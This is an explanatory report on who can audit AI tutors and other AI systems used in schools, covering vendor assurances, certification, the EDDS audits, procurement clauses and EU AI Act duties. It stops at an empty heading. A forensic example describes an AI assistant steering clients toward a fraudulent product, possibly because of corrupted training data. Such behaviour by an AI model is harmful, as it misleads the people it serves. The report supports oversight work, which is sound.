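# Who may inspect and audit an AI system used in a school or other institution

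## What there is to inspect, and who holds it

Schools use AI systems to tutor students, mark essays, predict who will drop out and watch for signs of harm. They usually buy these systems from a company, which often builds them on a model that another company trained. An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated claims or rules, and it ends in a finding. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several reasons for an audit, including to test whether a product complies with the law and whether it does what its maker says.

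Auditability is how far a system's design, records and access arrangements make such a check possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. The difference matters in a school because a vendor can publish a long, readable description of its product without giving anyone the means to check it.

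Who could do the checking depends first on who has the materials.

### One tutor, four parties

Suppose a school district buys an AI tutor that gives students hints when they ask about their homework. The tutor also screens students' messages and alerts the staff member in charge of safeguarding (protecting children from harm) when a message suggests self-harm, abuse or violence. The vendor that sells the tutor built it, but another company, the developer, trained the language model that writes the replies and charges the vendor to use it over the internet.

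The district is invented, but the product is fairly ordinary. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England (January 2026 version), says products for learners should record prompts and responses, alert staff to disclosures that may indicate a safeguarding issue, and keep current contact details for the school's safeguarding lead.

The developer holds the model's weights, the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the model writes. It also holds the training data and the results of its own tests. It may know almost nothing about the district. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that model providers do not necessarily know all the ways other companies use their models.

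The vendor holds most of what turns a general model into a tutor. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a student types anything. It runs filters that block certain messages and replies. Its product code determines what information the model receives about each student, and its alert rules set the score above which a message goes to staff. If the vendor lowers that threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the safeguarding lead gets more alerts, and the school could easily mistake the increase for more problems among the students. The vendor also keeps the logs, the automatic record of what students asked, what the tutor did and when. It does not normally have the developer's weights or training data.

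The district has the contract, the settings it chose and the user accounts. It also has information that neither company has unless the district shares it: which students have a disability plan (a document setting out the support a student with a disability should receive), what marks they got, and what staff found when they followed up an alert. Without those findings, nobody can tell how many alerts were false alarms.

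Students can read their own conversations, at least while the product displays them. They do not see the system prompt or the alert threshold, and they may never learn that an alert went out. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes job applicants in a similar position, who know that an AI system screened them but lack information about the factors it extracted, the scoring method or the thresholds.

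People who can see only their own case also can't see differences between groups. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a test of an assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI product, that drafts disability plans for American teachers. In outputs from July 2024, the recommendations differed by the student's race. A teacher would probably not have noticed, because every plan had the same format and confident tone.

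### Why nobody sees the whole

The instructions alone can come from several parties. According to Neumann and colleagues, the developer sets a base layer of system prompts, the companies that build on the model add their own, and each party sees only what it contributed. The end user sees none of it. Depending on the chain of companies, nobody may be well placed to know the complete set of instructions behind a given reply.

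The same goes for the rest of the system. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) looks at a company that must explain its predictions while relying on models it cannot probe as it would its own. It has to build its explanation from those its suppliers produce, which can become less reliable as they pass down the chain. Companies may also not pass on what they know about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this mostly to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a company may not realise it has created a risk. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) named the general problem the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as the limited view that each company has beyond its own contractual partners. The district has the same problem, with little view of the companies beyond its vendor.

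*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an example to show how access affects an investigation. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant from another company, and the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, but it cannot examine the inside of the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator investigating the same incident has only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from them, so it can be much less confident in its conclusion.

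The school district is worse off than the financial firm because the tutor's vendor holds the logs and the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely save the full text that the model received for a particular reply. If a parent complains in March about an answer from January, the district can reconstruct the exchange only from whatever records the vendor kept.

One party could in principle collect everything, but even the developer, with the deepest technical access, would still not see what happens in the classroom. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) make this point about auditors generally in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*: internal teams know the technology best, while users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests.

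### Querying, inspecting and auditing

People use "inspect" and "audit" loosely, so this section separates three acts. Querying the tutor means sending it a message and reading the reply. Inspecting it means looking at its records or internals, such as the system prompt, the logs or the weights. Auditing it means testing it against a claim, using queries, inspection or both. A parent who tries out the tutor for an evening has queried it, and a district officer who reads the vendor's alert rules has inspected it. Neither has audited it unless they tested a stated claim in a way that could have shown it to be false.

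An auditor's access to a system determines what they can test. The usual terms for levels of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI.

Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. With the tutor, an auditor could submit the same essay under two student profiles and compare the feedback. The auditor could also type invented messages of distress and, if given access to the staff inbox, check whether an alert arrives. If the tutor refuses a question, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, because black-box access does not let the auditor study the parts of a system separately.

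White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply) and train the model further. The auditor could look for signs that mentioning a disability changes how the model processes a student's work, even where the wording of the reply shows little sign of it. Partial access, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, is called grey-box access. Neither kind of access would reveal the alert threshold if, as is likely, the vendor's own code applies it.

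That requires outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. For the tutor, this would include the system prompt, the filter settings, the alert rules and whatever the vendor found when it tried the product on students with disabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate. The separation is useful to schools because a district might get the system prompt and alert rules from its vendor without anyone having access to the developer's weights. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" differently, for a party that has the logs, prompts and configuration but not the model.) Auditors and companies still disagree about how much of this access an audit needs, as Goyal, Cen and Ho describe in *Audits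 Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

A test can also leave out parts of the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how AI components fit together, finds that most performance evaluations measure the model. One audit in the review claimed to cover whole systems for classifying skin cancer but reported only measures of the models inside them. Likewise, a district would learn nothing about the vendor's prompt, filters and alerts from a good test report on the developer's model.

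### What makes a claim checkable

Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, in *Audits for Trust* (2025), offer a framework for judging whether anyone could audit an AI system used in learning. It has three parts:

- Verifiable claims about the system. These may concern validity (the outputs are correct), utility (the product helps with the task it is for) or ethics (it meets legal and moral standards).
- Evidence for or against each claim, in the form of documentation, logs or raw sources such as code and data. It may concern the system, the model or the data.
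- Means of validating the evidence, such as an interface through which auditors can run tests, monitoring tools, or explanations of individual outputs.

Researchers tested whether claims about an AI system could be audited, using the dropout prediction feature in Moodle, a widely used open-source learning platform. They drew seven claims from the documentation and related literature and judged only three effectively auditable. One was the claim that users always know when a prediction comes from AI, which the evidence was good enough to reject. The claim that the feature works equally well for learners regardless of location or financial situation could not be effectively audited. Nobody had published results by group, there was no public test data, and an auditor would have needed a live system and demographic records. Moodle's built-in evaluation mode was little help because it returns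 summary scores and discards the individual predictions. The researchers met these limits even though Moodle's source code is open to anyone, and a district buying a commercial tutor should not expect that access.

Now take a claim that the vendor in the example might make: *the tutor treats students with and without a disability plan alike*.

Nobody can test whether a system treats students alike until "alike" is defined, and the choice of definition can decide the result. A disability plan, for example, often exists so that a student gets different treatment, such as shorter instructions or more time. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarms across racial groups and found the tool biased, while the tool's developer defended it by a different standard of fairness.

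*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) offers workable measures for the tutoring half of the claim. It scores whether a tutor finds the student's mistake, withholds the answer, breaks the problem into steps, gives a next step the student can act on, and corrects in a suitable tone. It then keeps the question and a simulated student fixed, varies only what the tutor is told about the student, and checks whether the scores change. The tests cover gender, immigration background, first language and income. They leave out disability, but the same design would work for it. Among five tutors, the smallest model was the most consistent across groups, so a district cannot infer from a model's general ability that it will treat students even-handedly.

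The alerts need their own definition of fairness, perhaps that harmless messages set them off equally often in both groups. A student whose disability affects how they write might set off more false alerts, and no measure of tutoring quality would detect that.

Evidence from queries already shows that the worry is reasonable. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays with and without a line saying that the student had a learning disability. With the line added, the comments used simpler words, praised more and offered less substantive criticism. The twenty words most typical of this style rose from about 3.3 to 6.6 percent of the words counted. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that stating a disability changed the complexity of explanations of science and mathematics problems, with a gap of up to 0.38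 standard deviations, though the presence and direction of a gap depended on the model. Tan and colleagues tested models that are now old (GPT-4o was among the newer ones), without any vendor's product around them, so their study is better evidence that the test works than that today's tutor would fail it.

Such a test can mislead when run from a student account. Neumann and colleagues compared six commercial models and found that the same demographic fact produced more biased descriptions of people when it appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message. An auditor who types "I have a disability plan" into the chat may therefore get a different result from the one students get if the vendor's code inserts that fact into the system prompt. The auditor needs the vendor's help to find out how the product passes the fact to the model.

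| Evidence for the claim | Who has it | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to identical work with the plan status switched | Anyone with test accounts that allow the switch | Whether feedback differs |
| System prompt and the code that inserts student details | Vendor | Whether the product uses plan status, and how |
| Filter settings, alert rules and logs | Vendor | How often each student's messages set off alerts |
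| List of students with plans, and staff follow-up of alerts | District | Whether false alarms fall more on one group |
| Weights, training data and internal tests | Developer | Whether a difference originates in the model |

The alert question is hard to answer because the vendor has the logs and the district has the list of plans. Nobody can compare the two groups until the vendor or the district gives the other its sensitive records, or both give theirs to a third party. For validation, the auditor also needs test accounts that behave like real ones, an export of the logs, and some way to confirm that the documents describe the actual product. Fernsel and colleagues rank documentation as the easiest evidence to get and to understand, but add that auditors may need code and logs to check whether it is credible.

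So somebody has to be able to bring the pieces together, and there are five views about who that should be:

- The vendor should test its own product and vouch for it, since it has the code and the records, and the Department for Education already makes suppliers responsible for assuring that companies further up the chain meet its standards.
- The institution should be able to look for itself, as *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, requires, through independent processes that the vendor does not control.
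- Public authorities should inspect on everyone's behalf, because a regulator can demand records that a vendor would refuse to a single district.
- The people affected should have access of their own, and the Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* holds that teachers and parents must be able to understand, evaluate and if necessary override an AI system's decisions about a child's learning.
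- Independent auditors and researchers should do the testing, since, as Verma and colleagues report, outsiders tend not to regard a company's internal audits as credible.

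## Relying on the vendor's own assurances

The district in the example already depends on its vendor for most of what it knows about the tutor. One view is that this can work well enough. The vendor tests the product and tells schools it meets the relevant standards, sometimes with a certificate from another organisation, and schools choose among products based on those statements.

### The case for trusting the vendor

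The vendor can see faults that a single school can't. Suppose the tutor misses one disclosure of abuse in every 500. A school with twenty disclosures a year would probably go many years without a miss. A vendor serving 1,000 such schools would have about forty misses in its logs each year. If it searched for them, it would have enough cases to look for a cause. The vendor can also test a new version before any student uses it.

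The other practical argument is that thousands of schools cannot each afford to audit the same AI tutor, and few have anyone who could do it. Even the EDDS Institute, a critic of vendor assurances, says that separate assessments by schools and local authorities duplicate effort and lead to inconsistent judgements. A government-funded pilot in England found that schools had a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). With certification, one competent body checks the product and every buyer can use the result.

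Vendors also have good reasons not to publish the materials. A competitor could copy a good system prompt in minutes. The logs contain children's private messages, including disclosures of abuse. Some students would use published alert rules and filter settings to get around the safeguards. These are weaker reasons for refusing to show the materials to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and certification depends on someone outside the company being allowed to inspect them.

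### What each assurance tests

In England the main instrument so far is self-declaration. The Department for Education's product safety standards have thirteen parts, and a vendor compares its own product with them and publishes the result. The part on monitoring and reporting applies to products that learners use. Besides recording prompts and responses and alerting staff to disclosures, such a product should:

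- confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before activation, and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time
- alert staff when a student reaches harmful content or tries to, and explain to the student why it blocked something
- produce reports on these attempts that non-expert staff can understand
- give teachers figures on how long each student uses it, how often students ask it to do their thinking for them, and how personal the exchanges become, without directly disclosing what students wrote.

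Most of this is specific enough to test, but the standards leave the testing to the vendor. They call for "sufficient" testing of each new version without setting a number of tests or a pass mark, and the monitoring part sets no minimum period for keeping logs. Compliance is also voluntary. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, a minister said the department "continues to encourage" companies to comply. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for examples to show what the standards mean in practice, so two vendors could honestly declare compliance and mean different things by it.

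The declarations vary a lot. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI* has a summary table that marks categories "Aligned" and explains each in a sentence. The sentence on monitoring lists detailed logging, real-time notifications and teacher oversight. A school would need to ask who receives the notifications and how quickly.

Oak National Academy's *AI in education* is more useful because it discloses a limitation of Oak's own product. Oak, which provides free lesson materials, says its lesson-planning assistant logs all activity and stops users who create harmful material, but cannot alert supervisors or senior leaders.

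Teachmate (2026) says that the filtering and monitoring standards do not apply to its product because teachers use it, not learners. That is a fair reading of the standards, but it means that which standards the product has to meet depends on the vendor's own description of it. Teachmate still keeps logs of its outputs for 28 days. For a student tutor, that would be too short to settle a complaint made two months later.

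An outside reviewer assigns a privacy rating, but bases it on what the vendor has written. 1EdTech, a membership body of schools, universities and education companies, compares a vendor's published privacy policy with a checklist that includes what data an app collects and whether it uses them for advertising. A good rating shows that the policy contains the right promises, but not whether the company keeps them. Vendors complete 1EdTech's checklist for generative AI themselves.

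ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, concerns the company more than the product. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor from a certification body interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. The standard does not set a level of accuracy or fairness that a product must meet, so a vendor could in principle hold the certificate while selling an AI tutor that misses many disclosures. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so a school needs to check its scope.

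A report for the UK communications regulator Ofcom describes certification schemes in which an approved third party, usually appointed by a regulator, tests or audits a product against set requirements. In November 2026, England's Department for Education began consulting on a certification scheme that it would run for products used in schools. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that participation may become a legal requirement if few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). They follow *Edtech examined* (2026), in which the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported recurring gaps in compliance from its audits of 28 vendors. How much the scheme improves on self-declaration will depend on whether the certifiers test products or mostly read what vendors send them.

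### Microsoft's commitments to schools

A vendor can also put its assurances into a contract. In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" for schools. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, reports that New York City had declared a one-year moratorium on AI in its public schools a week earlier. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, every American school district can add the standard's protections to new or existing agreements from 1 November 2026.

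The standard has ten principles. Among other things, Microsoft may not train AI models on student or educator data, may not offer "companion-style" chatbots meant to foster emotional attachment, and must notify districts of a data breach within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the agreement and seek damages. Keierleber reported in December, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, that about two dozen districts had expressed interest, that Anthropic had since adopted the standard too, and that Microsoft had published a plain-language guide for parents.

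The threat of damages makes these promises more reliable than a statement on a website, but a district has to discover a breach before it can act on one. Anyone with a student account can test whether a chatbot will act like a companion, but schools can't see what data was used to train a model. The district has to rely on what Microsoft says about that data unless its contract also lets someone inspect the records.

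Critics mostly object to what the standard leaves out. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, told Keierleber that it was "a giant nothingburger" because it did not adequately address AI's effects on students' well-being and learning. Checking Microsoft's compliance with all ten principles would not resolve her objection, since a company can protect students' data perfectly and still sell a tool that teaches them little. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the privacy protections in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), but worried that schools would take the agreement as proof that the products are safe and effective, and that policymakers would think legislation unnecessary. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the union would "keep fighting" for legal standards, as Education Week (2026) reports. Microsoft presents the standard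 as a stopgap until governments make rules.

### What the EDDS audits found

The EDDS Institute audits education technology companies and their products. Between September and December 2025, it audited ten platforms widely used in UK schools. It described the results in written evidence to Parliament's Education Committee in May 2026.

Its auditors read each vendor's documents, inspected the technology, walked through the running system and assessed the organisation behind it. They then compared what the documents claimed with what they had seen. They covered eight areas:

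- organisational governance
- legal compliance
- data governance and privacy
- cybersecurity
- governance of AI
- safeguarding and well-being
- operational maturity
- transparency and accountability

For each finding, the auditors judged whether the vendor had demonstrated a safeguard, partially demonstrated it, or failed to provide evidence of it. A strong result in one area was not supposed to make up for a failure in another. Each audit ended in a pass, a conditional pass, or a fail.

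EDDS reports that vendors typically showed compliance through policies and statements but could not show that they had working controls. Several could not produce a complete data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that data protection law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. Others had little evidence of security testing, or weak or undocumented safeguarding controls. Governance of AI features was often underdeveloped or missing, and most platforms gave no clear information about how they produced their outputs. EDDS also found that a vendor with impressive compliance documents might lack working safeguards, while a technically sound product might have poor governance behind it. A school that judged the platforms by their documents could therefore have overrated some and underrated others.

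EDDS distinguishes documentation-based compliance from verification-based assurance. For an AI tutor, a reviewer of documentation would check that the vendor has a policy of alerting the safeguarding lead to disclosures of abuse. A reviewer doing verification would send the tutor invented disclosures, some with misspellings and slang, and time the alerts.

The published evidence has serious gaps. EDDS does not say how many platforms had each failing, so "several" could mean three or seven. It withholds the vendors' names, citing legal and market sensitivity, so outsiders cannot check the findings or hear the vendors' side, though it has offered the committee the full evidence. Its lowest rating covers both safeguards that are absent and safeguards that the auditors could not verify, and it counted restricted access as a risk in itself. A vendor that refused to cooperate could therefore get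 the same rating as one with no safeguard.

The two sample scorecards are also milder than the general conclusions. Vendor A, which sells maths and spelling games, is rated "strong" for its controls in four of the eight areas and "moderate" in the other four. It is rated strong on cybersecurity although the scorecard lists limited documented penetration testing (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), and strong on data governance although its impact assessment is incomplete. Vendor B, whose AI features summarise young children's behaviour and development, is rated strong on legal compliance despite the same kind of gap. It is hard to see how these ratings fit a method in which strengths cannot offset failures. Neither scorecard includes error rates for the AI features.

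EDDS also has an interest in the outcome. It recommends independent audits, and in the same month as its evidence, it launched an audit and certification service for education technology companies with the Access 4 Learning Community (A4L, 2026). If the government required such audits, EDDS would probably gain customers. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to want the counts and the full report before relying on them.

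### The vendors' reply

Vendors do not generally claim that schools alone are responsible for AI safety. RM Technology (2026), a British supplier, accepts that developers share the responsibility and says that this requires a clear risk assessment. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* is meant to help schools question suppliers. It gives examples of strong and weak answers for each of the thirteen standards, illustrated with the company's own AI maths tutor. Schools may well find these examples useful, but the company that chose what counts as a strong answer also sells a tutor.

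Vendors could also fairly object to parts of the EDDS audits, because a missing document does not prove that a safeguard is missing. A small company may test its product carefully but keep poor records. However, a school cannot distinguish that company from one that never ran the tests. The vendor can show that the safeguard works by letting someone watch it in operation.

### What a certificate can support

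How much a certificate is worth depends on what the certifier examined, so its value differs from claim to claim.

| Claim about the tutor | What a certificate can do |
|---|---|
| The vendor has procedures for managing AI risks and follows them | Support it, for the parts of the company the certificate covers |
| The privacy policy rules out advertising based on students' messages | Support it, if the certifier read the policy |
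| The vendor does not use students' messages for advertising | Support it only if the certifier traced where the data go |
| The tutor sends an alert when a student discloses abuse | Support it only for the version and the kinds of message that the certifier tested |
| Alerts reach the right person at this school | Very little, because this depends on the school's own settings and contact details |
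| The tutor treats students with and without a disability plan alike | Nothing, unless the certifier defined "alike" and tested for it |
| The tutor helps this school's students learn | Very little without evidence from students like them |

Certificates also go out of date. EDDS describes its ratings as snapshots and dates each one. A vendor might earn a certificate in September, switch to a new model in November and rewrite the system prompt over the winter holiday. Under the Department for Education's standards, the vendor should test each new version before release, but the school is then relying on the vendor's word again. If the district wants to know how the tutor behaves in its classrooms in January, somebody has to test the version its students are using.

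## Giving the school the right to inspect

The district is an obvious candidate to do that testing. It chose the tutor, answers to parents when something goes wrong, and has the list of disability plans that the vendor lacks. School staff also notice problems as they use a tool. In *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), Janice Mak of Arizona State University describes a teacher piloting an AI tool who saw that it was misreading or unfairly penalising English learners. Her story is second-hand and does not identify the product, but a vendor without a record of who was learning English would have struggled to spot the pattern.

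People who hold this view want the district to secure access when it buys the tutor, while it can still choose another vendor. A year later, teachers will have built lessons around the tutor, and the vendor will have little reason to hand over its system prompt. The vendor also needs to keep some records from the first day, such as which version of the prompt produced each reply, because a later agreement can't recover information that was never recorded.

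Public buyers elsewhere have written such terms. Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary terms for any public body, and the Commission calls them a working document. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a clause for contracts that cover large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

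### The terms to ask for

The EU clauses require the supplier to keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. Access "on a real time basis" is optional. A district that left out this option might have to argue that the supplier's general duty to provide information covers the logs behind a complaint. Owning the logs isn't enough, because they can sit on the supplier's servers in a format nobody else can open. The contract also needs to set a deadline for exports, specify a file format and list what each record contains.

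Under the GSA clause, the US government owns its data, but the final version excludes logs and metadata from the "Data Outputs" that count as government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). For systems that work through intermediate steps, such as looking up documents, the vendor must provide an audit trail. MeriTalk reports that this covers a summary of the recorded steps, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

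Privacy terms can hinder an audit. PGCPS, the school system of Prince George's County in Maryland, requires vendors to verify that their generative AI models will not retain student data, and adds that outputs "will not be linked to individual users or individual students". This restriction on linking makes it harder for a company to build profiles of children. Read literally, the restriction would also stop anyone from tracing a reply to the student who complained about it, or from comparing alerts for students with and without disability plans. A district could instead keep the link and control who may use it.

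**Notice of changes.** The GSA clause gives vendors seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains. The vendor therefore decides whether a change did harm. It may not have to report switching to a new model that it believes is better, though an outside test would be especially useful then. The EU clauses have a similar weakness. They require updated documentation after a "Substantial Modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Lowering the tutor's alert threshold might not count as one.

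It would be safer to list the events that require notice: a different model, an edited system prompt, a new filter, or a changed alert threshold. The vendor can report these without judging their effects. Norfolk Public Schools asks vendors for written notice before they add generative AI to a product, which covers ordinary software that gains a chatbot after a district buys it. GSA's first draft, from March 2026, also dealt with access to old and new models at the same time, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). A buyer with access to both could ask them the same questions and compare the answers.

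Staff need a test account that lets them use the tutor as a student would, without borrowing a child's account. The EU clauses require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment on request, but the supplier runs the test. Before the government amended it in June 2025, the Canadian directive reserved a "right to access and test" systems when a specific audit, investigation or court case made this necessary. The GSA clause is more useful for routine checks because it lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, without first suspecting a fault. It also overrides the vendor's commercial terms. A district needs something similar, because a vendor's standard terms may forbid the automated queries that a large test requires.

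The EU clauses set a good standard for technical documentation, which must allow the buyer "or a third party to assess the compliance" of the system. It includes the version number, any models from other companies and how the supplier modified them, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people. An optional article on explaining individual decisions extends to source code and training data.

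Canada required departments that used proprietary software components to obtain and safeguard "all released versions" of them. An investigator could then test the version that made a disputed decision, even if the supplier had since replaced it. This works well for software that a department installs, but the tutor's model runs on the developer's computers, so the vendor probably has no copy to deliver.

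The Canadian government kept the right to authorise external parties to review and audit these components. Under the more detailed EU clauses, the buyer may commission an audit each calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification, and may appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations.

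**Suspension.** After a failed audit under the EU clauses, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses it is "in default by operation of law", and what the buyer can do next depends on the rest of the contract and national law. A school might have to keep using a faulty tutor while it waits for repairs. Under the GSA clause, the government may suspend use "at any time". FedScoop notes that the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. A district would also want to stop paying during a suspension and to be able to switch off the tutoring while keeping the safeguarding alerts.

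### A school's duties under the EU AI Act

European schools will have legal duties to check some of the AI systems they use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law as amended in July 2026. The duties cover high-risk systems, including those used for admission, assessment and exam monitoring, for which they apply from December 2027. A tool that marks exams would count as high-risk, but a tutor that only gives hints probably would not.

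Article 26 lists the duties of deployers. A school must:

- use the system according to the vendor's instructions
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them
- monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the vendor and the regulator
- keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

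A school can monitor an AI system and correct its results only if the vendor has made both possible. The school has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the instructions need to explain what normal operation looks like. A teacher who knows only that a marking tool is "highly accurate" cannot tell whether five wrong marks in a class of thirty are a fault. The product also needs to let staff change a mark.

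The school's duty to keep logs covers only the logs under its control, so it may have almost nothing to keep when the vendor stores everything. The Act separately requires vendors to keep the logs they control, but Article 26 does not entitle the school to a copy. The school can obtain that right through its contract with the vendor.

Article 27 requires public schools, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess how most kinds of high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they first use them. The school describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the regulator.

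The school can write most of the assessment from its own knowledge. The risks are harder to assess. A school can list its students with disabilities, but it can't know how often the system misjudges their work unless somebody has tested for it. The law requires schools to take account of the vendor's information. In similar cases, they may also rely on an existing assessment by the vendor, which saves work but leaves them dependent on the vendor's account of its own product. The EU model clauses include an optional term requiring the supplier to help with the school's assessment.

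A school can also take on the vendor's legal duties unintentionally. If teachers start marking exams with a general chatbot that its maker did not sell for that purpose, the school may have turned it into a high-risk system under Article 25, and the law would then treat the school as its provider. The original company must normally supply documentation and technical access, but it is exempt if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the school with the provider's duties and no help from the company in meeting them.

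### How districts buy

The school district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, reviews AI products in two phases. Sequeira reports that vendors must accept that chat logs and all other user-generated data remain the district's exclusive property, and must state explicitly that they will not sell student data or train AI models on it. A vendor that accepted the district's ownership would find it hard to refuse to return the logs, though Allentown would still need staff who can analyse them.

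New York City requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do. Chicago began blocking unapproved AI products from its network in December, which gives it a way to enforce its rules. Sumner County, Tennessee, tried an AI literacy tool for five days in one classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to keep using it. A trial like this needs no special access and shows whether teachers find a product useful, but it would be unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

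San Francisco did much less. San Francisco Public Press' *School District Approves OpenAI Contract, Bypassing Board and Raising Student Privacy Concerns* reports that an official signed an agreement for up to 12,000 users of ChatGPT EDU before the school board had considered it. The order form left out the scope of use and the terms for handling data. The district adopted privacy terms that OpenAI had offered to San Bernardino, another California district. Under these terms, the school controls the data and OpenAI may not train on student data, but the terms do not specify what kinds of student data OpenAI would process or who may use the tool. The district said the agreement would cost it nothing, so it would have no payment to withhold if OpenAI broke the terms.

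### Skill and bargaining power

The main objection is that few districts could get strong terms, and many that did could not use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) notes that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the San Francisco Public Press that districts without staff or expertise often fall back on agreements the vendor wrote. The number of products makes this worse. Instructure, which sells software to schools, found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, though students and teachers used only about four each.

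Even a buyer as large as GSA narrowed its clause after heavy criticism from industry. The final version applies only where a language model is a material feature of the purchase, and it replaces detailed duties on neutrality with "reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective. If the federal government had to weaken its terms, a district with 5,000 students should not expect a large vendor to rewrite its contract. However, GSA did keep the useful rights to test and suspend.

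Districts can bargain together. The California Student Privacy Alliance has a standard privacy agreement and a searchable database of vendors that have signed it, so each district has less to negotiate, but the agreement covers only privacy. Districts can also buy through the federal purchasing schedule. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in 2025 that the schedule gave state and local governments cheaper access to the three companies' products. A district buying this way should check whether it also gets the federal government's inspection rights, because the lower price doesn't guarantee them.

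States can require these terms as well as encourage them, and Ohio has put one into law. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Technology provider student data and educational records use* (2024), education records that a technology company creates or holds under a contract with a district "are solely the property of the school district". Districts there don't have to bargain for ownership, although a vendor might dispute whether every chat log is an education record.

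The Federation's memo proposes six steps for states and the US Department of Education:

- statewide rules for buying AI
- impact assessments for high-risk systems
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing and analytics derived from law enforcement
- continued monitoring of performance, and a response to incidents
- state programmes for technical assistance and vendor accountability
- training for superintendents and senior administrators.

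The technical assistance would probably help small districts most. A state team would have people who understand the tutor's alert rules, and they could read the rules once on behalf of all the districts that use the tutor.

Model clauses save districts from drafting terms, but somebody still has to fill in the details. The accuracy annex in the EU version contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. For the tutor, the district would have to decide how many missed disclosures it would accept and how to count them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the 2025 update as minor and its commentary as little help in applying the clauses. The EU also has a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* suggests that even this may be excessive for many purchases.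 It would be sensible for a district to use the full set only for products that grade students, watch them or report on them.

### Three clauses for the district

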